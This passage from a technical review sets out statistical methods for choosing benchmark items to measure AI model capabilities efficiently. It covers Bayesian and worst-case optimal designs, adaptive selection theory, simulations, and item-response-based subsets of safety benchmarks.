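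The curve was fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. Using about 20% of the full evaluation budget gave nearly the same frontiers as using all the data. On two of the six benchmarks, GPQA and MUSR, 5% was enough.

One reason is probably that the nominal values came from real scores across the whole range of compute. The balance term also protects against a bad fit, because it doesn't depend on the nominal values. If ε is 0.01, the first model chosen from a range adds 4.6 to the sum of logarithms, the second adds 0.69, and the eleventh adds only 0.10. The term therefore strongly rewards choosing models from every range, even if the nominal curve is badly wrong.

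A wrong guess also does less harm in this problem than in testing a model with pass/fail items. A model's score carries information about y₀ at any compute, and also about L at high compute, whereas a pass/fail item at p = 0.99 carries almost no information about any capability. The aim was to predict the curve, so errors in the four parameters did no harm if they cancelled out.

It's unclear how much the nominal fit contributed, because Zhang and colleagues report results only for the combined criterion and don't compare it with random selection or with the balance term alone. Spreading the evaluations evenly over compute might have worked just as well. Differences between models from one period to the next could also hide small losses from the design. For an evaluator choosing test items, the most useful parts of the method are those that don't rely on the guess: some early responses to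 items of widely different difficulty, and a rule that keeps every region of the bank in the test.

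## Designing for a range of capabilities in advance

An evaluator who wants every model to take the same test must choose the items before seeing any responses. A fixed test lets the evaluator compare raw pass rates and run all the items in parallel. But a test designed around one guessed capability measures models far from that guess poorly. The evaluator can instead list the capabilities the models could plausibly have and choose items that work reasonably well across that range.

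### Averaging over a prior

Bayesian D-optimality describes the plausible capabilities by a prior distribution and maximises the average log-determinant:

$$\Phi(w) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}\,\log\det M(w;\boldsymbol{\theta})$$

In practice, the evaluator draws a sample of capability vectors from the prior and averages the criterion over the draws. Atkinson and Woods note that some statisticians call such designs pseudo-Bayesian, because the prior is used only to choose the design. The criterion doesn't include the prior as information about θ, and the evaluator may still estimate θ by maximum likelihood.

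Braess and Dette (2007) point out in *On the Number of Support Points of Maximin and Bayesian Optimal Designs* that dividing each determinant by the best one attainable at that θ changes Φ only by a constant. Maximising Φ therefore also maximises the geometric mean of the D-efficiency over the prior. A capability gets no extra influence just because every item is nearly useless at that level.

An average of concave functions is concave, so the equivalence theorem still holds. If ḡᵢ(w) is item i's sensitivity averaged over the prior, then moving a little of the budget to item i changes Φ at the rate ḡᵢ(w) − d, and an allocation is optimal exactly when no average sensitivity exceeds d. The same inequality between means again gives a certificate that the geometric mean, over the prior, of the design's efficiency relative to the Bayesian optimum is at least d/max ḡᵢ(w).

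Frank-Wolfe needs only two changes. It ranks items by average sensitivity, and it finds the step size by a one-dimensional search because the closed form applies only to a single θ. Take the earlier coding, mathematics and mixed items, and suppose that the capabilities (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally likely. With equal shares, mixed items have sensitivities of 2.00, 0.76 and 2.48 at the three capabilities, an average of 1.74. Coding and mathematics items each have 2.00, 2.62 and 1.76, an average of 2.13. The algorithm therefore moves budget away from mixed items and ends with 37% coding, 37% mathematics and 26% mixed. The certificate guarantees that the equal shares were at least 94% as good as this optimum, and the true figure is 99%.

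Greedy selection adds the item with the largest average of log(1 + xᵢ), where xᵢ now depends on θ. Its 63% guarantee still holds because an average of submodular functions is submodular. But it can now choose a different item from Wynn's algorithm, which picks the largest average xᵢ. Suppose two capabilities are equally likely. An item with x = 4 at one and 0 at the other has an average x of 2 and an average gain of 0.80, while an item with x = 1.5 at both has an average x of 1.5 and an average gain of 0.92. Wynn's algorithm picks the first item, and greedy selection picks the second.

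### Why the items spread out

With one capability and a single guess, all the budget goes to items of one difficulty. Suppose instead that θ is either −h or h, with equal probability, and that the bank has items of every difficulty, all with discrimination 1. Items of difficulty 0 are a natural compromise, and using only those is optimal if

$$\frac{\lambda(h-b)+\lambda(h+b)}{2\,\lambda(h)} \le 1 \quad\text{for every difficulty } b$$

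where the left-hand side is the average sensitivity of an item of difficulty b. For b near 0, the outcome depends on whether the weight curve λ bends downwards or upwards at h. Its second derivative is λ(1 − 6λ), so it bends downwards only where λ is above 1/6, which means pass probabilities between 0.21 and 0.79. This gives a limit of h = 1.32. Beyond it, the optimal design splits the budget equally between difficulties b and −b, where cosh b = cosh h − 2/cosh h.

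| Capability | Optimal difficulties | Efficiency of the optimal design | Efficiency with all items at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0 | 79% | 79% |
| ±1.5 | ±0.96 | 61% | 60% |
| ±2 | ±1.84 | 54% | 42% |
| ±3 | ±2.98 | 50% | 18% |

When the two possible capabilities are ±3, the design is practically two separate tests of half the length, one for each capability. With discrimination a, the split begins when ah exceeds 1.32, so it begins at a smaller h when items are more discriminating.

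Bürkner and colleagues derive necessary conditions for a single difficulty to remain optimal under symmetric priors. For items of discrimination 1, the curvature test above gives the necessary condition that λ(θ) average at least 1/6 over the prior. A normal prior violates this condition when its standard deviation exceeds about 1.7 logits.

As the prior widens further, the optimal design needs more than two difficulties. Braess and Dette proved for a broad class of models that the number of distinct points in the optimal design grows without limit. Their examples include the one-parameter logistic curve with L equally likely capabilities one logit apart. But the number can grow very slowly. In another of their examples, an exponential curve with a uniform prior on decay rates from 1 to 200, the Bayesian design has only two points, one of which receives 96% of the observations.

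### Designing for the worst case

Some evaluators can say which capabilities are possible but not how likely each one is. They can use a minimax design, which maximises the smallest value of det M(w; θ) over the possible capabilities. However, the smallest determinant often occurs at a capability where no design does well.

Suppose the bank has only items of difficulty 0 and 2, all with discrimination 1, and the capability is either 0 or 5. At 5, the harder items give only 0.045 units of information each and the easier ones give less, so 5 is the worst case whatever the mix of items, and the minimax design uses only the harder items. For a model at 0, this design gives 42% of the information that the easier items would give. If we replace 5 with 10, the design stays the same, although each harder item now gives only 0.0003 units for the stronger model.

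A maximin-efficiency design instead maximises the smallest D-efficiency, so it is judged at each capability against the best design the bank allows there. In the example, it allocates 60% of the budget to hard items and is 65% efficient at both capabilities. Replacing 5 with 10 barely changes either figure. The two criteria differ only when the attainable determinant varies with θ, as it does when the bank has too few suitable items at the extremes.

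The same contrast appears with two capabilities. The table compares designs for the three item types when θ is (0, 0), (2, 2) or (2, −2).

| Design | Coding / mathematics / mixed | Efficiency at (0, 0) | At (2, 2) | At (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal at (0, 0) | 33% / 33% / 33% | 100% | 77% | 98% |
| Bayesian, equal prior | 37% / 37% / 26% | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| Minimax | 50% / 50% / 0% | 87% | 100% | 61% |
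| Maximin efficiency | 41% / 41% / 18% | 97% | 88% | 88% |

The minimax design is the optimal design for (2, 2), where all the items are too easy, and it does badly at (2, −2).

Maximin designs are harder to compute because the worst capability can switch as the shares change, which leaves the objective with kinks. Biedermann and Dette (2005), in *Numerical Construction of Parameter Maximin D-Optimal Designs for Binary Response Models*, avoid this by solving a series of smooth problems that approach the maximin one. In Frank-Wolfe, the same idea means averaging the sensitivities with weights proportional to

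$$\pi_s\,E_s^{-r}$$

where πₛ is the prior probability of capability s and Eₛ is the current design's efficiency there. Setting r = 0 gives Bayesian D-optimality, and raising r shifts the weight towards whichever capabilities the design serves worst. Biedermann and Dette increase their exponent tenfold at a time and usually need four steps or fewer.

They also use the theorem that every maximin-efficiency design is Bayesian D-optimal for some prior. This prior, called the least favourable prior, puts probability only on the capabilities for which the design is least efficient. In the table, it assigns 58% to (2, 2), 42% to (2, −2), and none to (0, 0).

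The main objection to maximin designs, which Atkinson and Woods raise, is that they often combine the designs for the edges of the region, where capabilities may be very unlikely. If a model in the one-capability example has only a 10% chance of having a capability of 5, the Bayesian design puts 2% of the budget into hard items, compared with 60% for the maximin design. The Bayesian design is then 99% efficient at 0 but only 16% efficient at 5. Atkinson and Woods suggest drawing capabilities from the prior and looking at the whole distribution of a design's efficiencies, which would reveal such a weak spot.

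### Worst-case designs in psychometrics

Berger, King and Wong (2000), in *Minimax D-Optimal Designs for Item Response Theory Models*, applied the worst-case approach to the two-parameter logistic model. They studied calibration, where the designer chooses test takers instead of items. They found that minimax designs, which need no interim results, can be nearly as efficient as sequential designs, which update the parameter estimates as responses arrive. In *D-Optimal Sequential Sampling Designs for Item Response Theory Models*, Berger (1994) had built a sequential procedure by modifying Wynn's algorithm.

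How well a fixed design can do depends on how much the designer already knows. *Application of Optimal Designs to Item Calibration* reduces the calibration of a two-parameter item to a logistic regression. Biedermann and Dette computed maximin designs for this regression model, and their regions of uncertainty correspond to ranges for the item's location and discrimination.

| Location | Discrimination | Worst-case efficiency, two ability levels | Worst-case efficiency, any number of levels |
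|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 1 to 1.5 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| −1 to 1 | 0.67 to 1.5 | 73.4% | 78.9% |
| −1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 59.4% | 74.0% |

For the last region, the best design takes 28% of the responses from test takers at −1.56, 44% from those at 0 and 28% from those at 1.56. The third level raises the worst-case efficiency by almost 15 points but lowers efficiency elsewhere. At the centre of the region, where location is 0 and discrimination is 1.5, the two-level design is 100% efficient and the three-level design is 87% efficient.

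These results are encouraging for calibration, but choosing test items is a harder problem. Biedermann and Dette let the designer use any ability level, which makes the best attainable determinant the same for every location and discrimination. Minimax and maximin-efficiency designs therefore coincide, and no case where every design performs poorly can determine the minimax design. When an evaluator chooses from a finite bank, such a case can determine it.

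### Fixed subsets of safety benchmarks

For AI benchmarks, the obvious prior is the set of models that evaluators have already tested. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used earlier models this way to choose fixed subsets of six safety benchmarks. It counted a safe response as a pass and fitted a separate two-parameter response model, with a single capability, to each benchmark. The number of AI models ranged from 29 to 82.

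The total-information rule sums each item's information over the M earlier models and selects the items with the highest sums. This is equivalent to maximising average information under an empirical prior that gives each earlier model a probability of 1/M. Bayesian D-optimality instead maximises the average logarithm of the information, so extra information about a model counts for less when the test already measures that model well. The total-information rule has no such diminishing returns and can keep adding items for those models.

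Their marginal-information rule corrects this. It adds items one at a time, each time choosing the item that most reduces the sum of the earlier models' standard errors:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S} I_i(\theta_m)}}$$

For small additions to the test, the value of item i under all three criteria has the form Σₘ Jₘ⁻ˢ Iᵢ(θₘ), where Jₘ is the information the test already gives about model m. The exponent s is 0 for total information, 1 for Bayesian D-optimality and 3/2 for marginal information. A higher exponent directs more of the budget to poorly measured models.

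Suppose eight earlier models have capability 0 and two have capability 4. The bank has plenty of items of difficulty 0 and plenty of difficulty 4, all with discrimination 1.

| Rule | Share of items with difficulty 4 | Efficiency for the eight models | Efficiency for the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total information | 0% | 100% | 7% |
| Bayesian D-optimality | 15% | 86% | 21% |
| Marginal information | 25% | 77% | 30% |
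| Maximin efficiency | 50% | 54% | 54% |

The marginal rule shares some of the minimax problem because it uses raw standard errors instead of efficiencies. If the bank can provide only a hundredth as much information about one model as about another, the first model counts ten times as much in the sum when their efficiencies are equal.

With several capabilities, averaging the information matrices can hide the fact that a test fails for every model. If the coding items are informative only for half of the earlier models and the mathematics items only for the other half, the determinant of the average matrix is well above zero, yet the test can't measure both capabilities for any one model. The average log-determinant reveals this failure because it is minus infinity.

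To test the rules, Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly set aside ten models at random and used the rest to calibrate the items and choose the subset. They measured the rank correlation between the ten models' results on the subset and their safety scores on the full benchmark, and averaged it over 70 to 100 splits. The table compares the fixed subsets with adaptive selection, which chooses items for each model separately, and with random items scored by the raw rate of safe responses. A third fixed rule chooses items by marginal information but takes them in turn from the four quarters of the difficulty range. For every benchmark except SafetyBench, the test length is the shortest one tried at which adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.90.

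| Benchmark (items in full) | Items run | Adaptive | Marginal | Marginal by quarters | Total | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (1,000) | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (400) | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (100) | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology (1,273) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
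| SafetyBench (11,435) | 68 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The marginal rule matched or beat the total rule on every benchmark, as expected from the theory. The gap was widest on Anthropic Red Team, where the total rule did worse than random selection. There, 67 of the 77 models gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, but their estimated capabilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The total rule ignores diminishing returns, so it can easily leave part of such a range uncovered.

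Choosing items in advance with the marginal rule lowered rank correlation by at most 0.05 compared with adaptive selection. The rule's advantage over random selection was large on AIR-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests but absent on HarmBench and WMDP. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection and the plain marginal rule were still at 0.82 with 3,000. Errors in the item parameters may explain this, because only 19 models were available to calibrate that benchmark's items in each split. Drawing items from all four quarters of the difficulty range raised the marginal rule's correlation at 3,000 items to 0.91, still below the 0.97 for random selection.

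A subset can also get a high rank correlation by putting ten models in roughly the right order, even if it measures none of them precisely.

### The price of a fixed test

A test designed for a range of capabilities is less efficient at each capability than a test matched to it. If the evaluator spreads items of discrimination a evenly over a range of R logits, each item gives an average of a/R units of information about a model well inside the range, because the area under an item's information curve is a. A perfectly matched item gives a²/4, so the spread test's efficiency is 4/(aR). For a range of 10 logits and discrimination 1, this is 40%, so the spread test needs 250 items to give as much information as 100 matched ones.

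Doubling the discrimination halves the efficiency to 20% but doubles the information per item, from 0.1 to 0.2 units. Highly discriminating items are therefore still the better choice when their difficulties cover the whole range of capabilities, although they perform poorly when all their difficulties are set to a single wrong guess.

A prior based on old models can also fail to cover a new model's capability. Spagliardi and colleagues split their models at random, so the test models resembled the calibration models, and their results don't show how well a subset works on a later generation. They warn that the item parameters are specific to the models they evaluated. They also discarded items with almost no variation in the earlier models' responses, including items that every earlier model failed. Those items might be the most informative ones for a much stronger model.

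*Optimal Test Design for Estimation of Mean Ability Growth* covers how to choose test items when examinees' average ability will have grown by an uncertain amount since an earlier test. An evaluator can likewise extend the prior beyond the best existing model. When the possible capabilities are far apart, Bayesian D-optimality gives each one a share of the budget roughly equal to its probability. If there is a 10% chance of a much stronger model, the design therefore reserves about 10 items in a test of 100 for it. This raises the standard errors for the other models by about 5%. If the stronger model appears and the 10 items match its capability, they measure it with a standard error of 0.63 logits at discrimination 1. Such items are hard to find, because calibration can't rank items that no earlier model has passed.

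## Estimating and selecting in turn

A fixed test has to spend many of its items on capability levels far from the tested model's own. An evaluator who sees each response before choosing the next item can avoid most of this waste by alternating between estimation and selection:

1. Run a few starting items whose loadings together cover every capability, so that the information matrix has an inverse.
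2. Estimate θ from all the responses so far.
3. Recompute the weight λᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) of every item at the new estimate, including the items already in the test.
4. Run the item with the largest sensitivity, λᵢaᵢᵀM⁻¹aᵢ.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

This is plug-in selection, since it treats the current estimate as the true value. Freise and colleagues call it the adaptive Wynn algorithm because it is the same as Wynn's algorithm when θ is fixed.

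Suppose the item types are the same three as before (coding, mathematics and mixed, all of difficulty 0), and a model passes three of four coding items and one of four mathematics items. The estimate is (1.10, −1.10). At this estimate, coding and mathematics items each have a sensitivity of 2 and mixed items have 5.33, so the evaluator runs a mixed item. A pass moves the estimate to (1.56, −0.73), and a failure moves it to (0.73, −1.56). After a pass, the weight of each of the four coding items already in the test drops from 0.188 to 0.144. The sensitivities become 1.74 for coding, 1.91 for mathematics and 3.40 for mixed items, so the next item is also mixed.

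Each round is one step of Frank-Wolfe with Wynn's step size, 1/(n + 1), except that the objective, log det M(w; θ̂), changes whenever the estimate θ̂ does. For pass/fail items, greedy selection by the determinant makes the same choices as this loop, so results about the loop also apply to greedy selection.

### Two reasons for doubt

The usual formula for the error of an estimate, M⁻¹, assumes that the items were fixed in advance, but in the loop they depend on earlier responses. Kim, Ahn and Min (2025) point out in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing* that any proof that the loop works risks circular reasoning, because the estimate becomes accurate quickly only if the items are nearly optimal, which requires the estimate to be accurate already.

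At the true θ, the difference between a response and its pass probability, y − p, has an expected value of zero given everything that happened before, whichever item the rule chose. The differences therefore average out over a long test as they would with fixed items, which answers part of this worry. Freise and colleagues base their proofs on this zero expected value. It holds only if the evaluator chooses each item using past responses alone, so dropping an item after its run has gone badly would violate it.

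The other doubt is whether a loop that optimizes only the next item will reach the right combination of items for estimating several capabilities. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (Li and Zhao, 2024) illustrates the problem with three item types, whose logits are θ₁ − 0.1, θ₂ and θ₁/2 + θ₂. No estimator can converge to the truth unless the test keeps adding items of at least two types. The best proportions also depend on θ. When θ₁ is 1, for example, the design that minimizes mean squared error uses all three types if θ₂ is low but only the first two if θ₂ is high.

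### Why the loop doesn't neglect a capability

The inverse matrix in the sensitivity guarantees that no item type's share of the test can keep growing past 1/d, where d is the number of capabilities. If items of type i make up a share wᵢ of the test, they contribute wᵢIᵢ to M, which is enough to keep their sensitivity at or below 1/wᵢ. By the equivalence theorem, the largest sensitivity in the bank is always at least d. A type whose share exceeds 1/d therefore can't have the largest sensitivity, so the loop picks another type. With two capabilities, this happens once a type's share exceeds one half.

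This holds at every estimate, however wrong. In a test of only coding and mathematics items, for example, the weights λ cancel out of both sensitivities, which depend only on the shares. A bad estimate can distort the proportions, but the sensitivities will still show that the test has hardly measured mathematics.

With three or more capabilities, items of many different types could still leave the same direction unmeasured. Freise and colleagues also prove a bound for this case. If at most a share s of the test's items carry any information about some direction, then some item in the bank has a sensitivity of at least 1/s, which is 100 when s is 1%. An item that adds nothing in that direction could still be selected, but only if its own sensitivity were as high, which would require a second neglected direction. Their proof rules this out one dimension at a time.

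Li and Zhao note that methods for related problems usually force exploration, either in a separate first stage or by choosing at random with some small probability. Selecting items by the inverse information matrix needs neither. Li and Zhao prove that at least a fixed share of the test goes to some set of item types that together cover every capability.

Freise and colleagues show that, for any sequence of estimates within a bounded region, the information per item stays above some positive constant in every direction. The maximum-likelihood estimate therefore converges to the true θ, whatever estimates guided the selection. The evaluator needs only varied items to get a good estimate, and once the estimate is good, the items selected with it are nearly optimal too.

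The bounded region matters because it stops the weights from falling to zero. Freise and colleagues find the assumption unsatisfying, but they still need it for their proofs. The assumption also makes the positive constant very small. If each capability lies between −3 and 3, the weight of a mixed item can range from 0.0025 to 0.25, so a design may be guaranteed only 1% as much information at the true θ as at the estimate.

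### How fast the design improves

Let hₙ be the amount by which log det M(w; θ), at the true θ, falls short of its maximum after n items. The D-efficiency is then e^(−hₙ/d). Because the objective is concave, moving 1/(n + 1) of the way towards the best allocation would remove at least that fraction of the shortfall. Adding the item with the largest true sensitivity does at least as well, apart from an error of order 1/n² due to curvature. If the wrong estimate changes every sensitivity by at most εₙ, the chosen item's true sensitivity is within 2εₙ of the largest. Together these give

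$$h_{n+1} \le \Big(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\Big)h_n + \frac{2\varepsilon_n}{n+1} + \frac{C}{n^2}$$

for some constant C, which exists because M stays away from matrices with no inverse. Multiplying by n + 1 and adding up the rounds shows how the errors accumulate. If the evaluator knew θ, every εₙ would be zero, and the shortfall would be of order log n/n, as Li and Zhao also find for this case. An estimate from n responses typically has an error of order 1/√n. The sum of such errors over n rounds is of order √n, which leaves a shortfall of order 1/√n.

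Li and Zhao's theorem matches this calculation. With probability 1, n^β times the shortfall tends to zero for every β below 1/2. Quadrupling the test length therefore roughly halves the bound on the shortfall. The theorem gives no constant, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how large the shortfall is at 50 items.

### What the theorems cover

The table compares the settings. All the results assume that the response model is correct and that the evaluator knows the item parameters.

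| Work | Items | Criterion | Result in long tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freise and colleagues | Repeatable, from a finite bank or a continuous range | D-optimality | The information matrix converges to the D-optimal one |
| Li and Zhao | Repeatable, finitely many types | D-optimality, A-optimality and others | The design converges to the optimum, with a rate |
| Kim and colleagues | Repeatable, every difficulty in a range, one capability | Largest information | The risk of a large error falls at the best possible rate |
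| Lee and Li, first setting | Finitely many types, with enough items of each | Weighted A-optimality | Lowest possible weighted squared error |
| Lee and Li, second setting | Each item different and used once | Any | Normal errors, if the information matrix settles down; optimality unproved |

When items can be repeated, greedy selection therefore becomes D-optimal in the limit, even though the evaluator starts without knowing θ. The error of the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches a normal distribution with covariance M\*⁻¹/n, where M\* is the information matrix of the best design at the true θ. Knowing θ from the start would not give a smaller confidence ellipsoid asymptotically.

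For the logistic response model, Li and Zhao need only three conditions. The true θ must lie inside a bounded region, and the loadings in the bank and those of the starting items must each cover every capability. The shares of the item types also converge if only one allocation is optimal. Their results extend to tests that stop once the estimated standard error is small enough. Li and Zhao say that earlier theory of this kind covered only a single capability.

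Li and Zhao prove that the loop attains the smallest possible mean squared error in the limit only if the selection rule matches the loss. For the sum of squared errors, the matching rule is A-optimality, so D-optimal selection may leave a somewhat larger sum. The theorem compares the loop with unbiased estimators, and maximum likelihood is slightly biased in short tests. However, another theorem in the paper supports the same conclusion for a broader class of estimators.

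With one capability, a D-optimal rule picks the most informative item. Kim and colleagues prove that under this rule, the probability that the final estimate misses by more than a margin ε falls roughly like exp(−TI\*ε²/2) for small ε, where T is the number of items and I\* is the information from a perfectly matched item. No other reasonable method can make it fall faster. For Rasch items, I\* is 1/4, so the exponent for 100 items and a margin of half a logit is about −3.1.

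Their proof handles the circular dependence between estimating and selecting by splitting the test into two parts. In the first part, the estimate comes within √ε of the truth and, with high probability, stays there for the rest of the test. Every later item then has a difficulty within √ε of the best one, because the rule keeps a constant distance between the estimate and the next difficulty. That is close enough for the second part to reach the best possible rate.

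### Items that run only once

The theory is weaker when each question runs only once per model, as is usual in benchmarks. Lee and Li treat this case in two ways. In their first setting, the bank has a fixed number of item types, each with enough different items to fill a whole test, so a type can be chosen repeatedly without repeating a question. They prove that A-optimality, with their adjustable weight for nuisance capabilities, reaches the lowest possible weighted error in this setting. Li and Zhao's result for D-optimality also carries over, since items of one type are interchangeable in the response model.

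In the second setting, every item has its own parameters. Lee and Li prove that the estimate converges and has normal errors, but they must assume that the average information matrix stays invertible and converges to a fixed limit. For repeatable items, both conditions follow from the selection rule. The result covers any selection rule that meets the assumptions, so it justifies the usual standard errors for D-optimal selection but does not show that this selection is good. They leave open whether any rule is optimal in this setting.

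An evaluator can partly fill the gap by checking the finished test. They can find its D-efficiency at any assumed θ by comparing the determinant of its information matrix with that of the best capped design at that θ. If the efficiency is above 90% at the final estimate and at points all around the confidence ellipsoid, the test was close to optimal for every capability vector that is plausible given the responses.

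### Simulated tests

Lee and Li simulated tests of two capabilities, each with a true value of −1, 0 or 1. They ran 500 tests of 30 items for each of the nine combinations, using two item banks. One bank had 100 copies of each of 30 item types, and the other had 200 different items. The table shows the squared errors of the two capability estimates, added together and averaged over the nine combinations.

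| Bank | A-optimal | D-optimal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 types, 100 copies each | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.94 |
| 200 different items, used once | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.14 |

D-optimal selection cut the error by about 70% compared with random selection. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of items, a random test would need three to four times as many items to be as accurate. The advantage was about as large when each item could be used only once, which is somewhat reassuring because the theory is incomplete for that case.

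A-optimality had about 10% less error than D-optimality in both banks. With 4,500 tests per rule, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the 2% gap that Mulder and van der Linden found could be. In the bank of 200 items, A-optimality did better at all nine combinations. The theory predicts that A-optimality will do better when the measure is squared error.

Lee and Li also ran single tests of 100 items to see how soon the A-optimal selection stabilized. With the 30 types and a true θ of (−1, 0), the rule used only five types. The shares of four of them were about the same after 30 items as after 100, while the fifth type's share kept falling. An optimal design for two capabilities needs at most four types, so the rule probably selected the fifth because its early estimates of θ were inaccurate. With the 200 different items, the mix of discriminations and difficulties after 30 items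 was also close to the mix after 100. This stability doesn't establish that the selection was optimal, and the error figures compare the rules only with each other.

Li and Zhao provide the missing comparison for their example with three item types. They ran 20,000 simulated tests with a true θ of (1, 0), using A-optimal selection after nine starting items, three of each type. They compared this loop with an ideal rule that is given the true θ and keeps the shares of the item types as close as possible to the best proportions. The loop's error was almost the same as the ideal rule's, and lower than that of a rule that drew each item at random according to the best proportions. Estimating θ during the test therefore added very little error here. The example is easy, however, because the bank has only one difficulty per type, so a wrong estimate can affect only the proportions.

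The results for the confidence intervals are also encouraging. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in about 98% of tests with 25 items and in 95% to 96% of tests with 50 or 100 items.

Results were worse with many unknowns. In simulations of ranking objects by pairwise comparisons, with 50 unknown scores and 150 comparisons, the design was still far from the optimum, though much better than choosing pairs uniformly. Few evaluators will estimate 50 capabilities, but the simulation shows that the number of items per capability matters more than the total number of items.

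Li and Zhao also tested the loop on real preferences among 100 kinds of sushi. The loop recovered the full ranking better than uncertainty sampling, which always chose the pair whose outcome was hardest to predict. On a benchmark, uncertainty sampling would pick the item with a pass probability nearest 50%, regardless of what the test has already measured.

### The cost of learning in a short test

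For tests of 20 to 100 items, a rough calculation is more useful than the limit theorems. Suppose the bank has items of every difficulty, so the evaluator can always find one with even odds at the current estimate. After k well-chosen items, each type in the design has a sensitivity of about d, and its weight is 1/4, so the estimate of its logit has a variance of about 4d/k. An item whose logit is off by a small amount z keeps about 1 − z²/4 of its information. The next item therefore loses a fraction d/k on average. Adding these losses over a test of n items gives a total of about

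$$d\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n\right) \approx d\,\ln n$$

items. The discrimination has dropped out: sharper items suffer more from a given error in θ, but they also make that error smaller.

| Capabilities | 20 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 16% | 9% |
| 3 | 45% | 23% | 14% |

The table shows the share of the test that is lost in this way. The largest figures are the least reliable, because the approximation is inaccurate when the estimate is off by several logits. The figures suggest that a 100-item adaptive test is close to optimal for up to three capabilities, but that a 20-item test is not. They also suggest that the shortfall in a well-stocked bank shrinks like log n/n, considerably faster than the rate Li and Zhao prove for banks in general.

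Most of the loss comes at the start, when the estimate may not even be finite. If the test begins with two coding and two mathematics items and the model has even odds on each, it has a 75% chance of getting both items right or both wrong in at least one type. The maximum-likelihood estimate of that capability is then infinite. With five items of each type, the chance of getting all five right or all five wrong in at least one type is 12%.

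When the estimate is infinite, the algorithm of Kim and colleagues runs the hardest or easiest item available. Suppose a bank has Rasch items with difficulties from −5 to 5, and a model of capability 0 passes a first item of difficulty 0. The estimate is then infinite, so the second item has difficulty 5, and the model almost certainly fails it. The estimate is now 2.5, so the third item has difficulty 2.5. If the model fails that too, the fourth has difficulty 1.19. These four items give 0.51 units of information, about half of what four items matched to the model's capability would give. The lost information is worth about two matched items, which hardly matters in a test of 100 items but is a tenth of a test of 20.

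### Getting through the first items

The simplest remedy is a prior distribution, which keeps every estimate finite and the information matrix invertible from the start. Lee and Li trace the D-optimal version of this rule to a 1996 paper by Segall. In the example above, a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 moves the estimate to only 0.40 after the model passes the first item. If it then fails an item of difficulty 0.40, the estimate falls to 0.07. The first three items together give 99% of the attainable information.

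The same prior works badly for a model much stronger than any the evaluator has seen. If the model passes five items in a row, each matched to the current estimate, the estimate still reaches only 1.54. A wider prior, with a variance of 9, adapts faster and moves the estimate to 1.56 after a single pass. The prior's influence fades as the test grows, because the prior's information is fixed. The evaluator can also use the prior only to select items and report the maximum-likelihood estimate. Freise and colleagues' theorems allow this, provided that the estimates used for selection also converge to the truth.

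Another remedy is to begin with items of widely different difficulty. Suppose a model has capability 2 and the test starts with five Rasch items. The model has a 53% chance of passing all five if they all have difficulty 0, but a 5% chance if their difficulties are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The spread-out items give almost as much information (0.48 compared with 0.52). For a model of capability 4, they give about four times as much information as the items of difficulty 0. For a model of capability 0, they give only 0.50, compared with 1.25, a loss equal to the information from three items of difficulty 0.

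Even if n₀ starting items provide no information, choosing the rest optimally gives a D-efficiency of at least 1 − n₀/n. Six starting items can therefore reduce D-efficiency by at most 6% in a test of 100 items, but by up to 30% in a test of 20. A good prior is more useful for a short test, while a long test can start with a generous spread of items that doesn't depend on a prior and lose little efficiency.

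### A pilot and one optimised batch

Running items one at a time can be slow. If each item is an agent task that takes an hour, a sequential test of 100 items takes 100 hours, even when the evaluator has enough machines to run them all at once. A two-stage design takes two hours. The evaluator runs a pilot batch of varied items, estimates θ, and then runs all the remaining items as a second batch optimised for that estimate. Li and Zhao mention similar two-stage methods in sequential hypothesis testing, which go back to work by Chernoff in 1959.

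The pilot has to be long enough to guide the second batch, but each pilot item is less informative than a matched one. In the earlier example, with one capability, a range of 10 logits and items of discrimination 1, pilot items spread evenly over the range are 40% efficient, so 20 of them are worth 8 matched ones. By the same approximation as before, each of the other 80 items then loses about 1/8 of its information. The pilot loses the equivalent of 12 matched items and the second batch loses about 10, so the whole test is about 78% efficient, almost twice as efficient as a single spread-out batch.

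In this example, the best pilot length for a 100-item test is about 20 items. The best pilot length grows with the square root of the test length, so for a 400-item test it is about 41 items, and efficiency rises to 88%. Adding a third batch to the 100-item test also helps. Batches of 10, 20 and 70 items are about 85% efficient, which closes a good part of the gap to a fully sequential test.

The evaluator has to optimise the second batch as a whole, because ranking items once by their sensitivity after the pilot and running the top 80 can produce a very inefficient test. Suppose the pilot contains 10 coding and 10 mathematics items and the estimate is (0, 0). Mixed items then have the highest sensitivity, so all 80 items would be mixed, and the full test would have a D-efficiency of 71%. Frank-Wolfe, or greedy selection that updates the matrix after each pick, instead adds about 23 coding,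 23 mathematics and 34 mixed items, which brings the full test to one third of each type.

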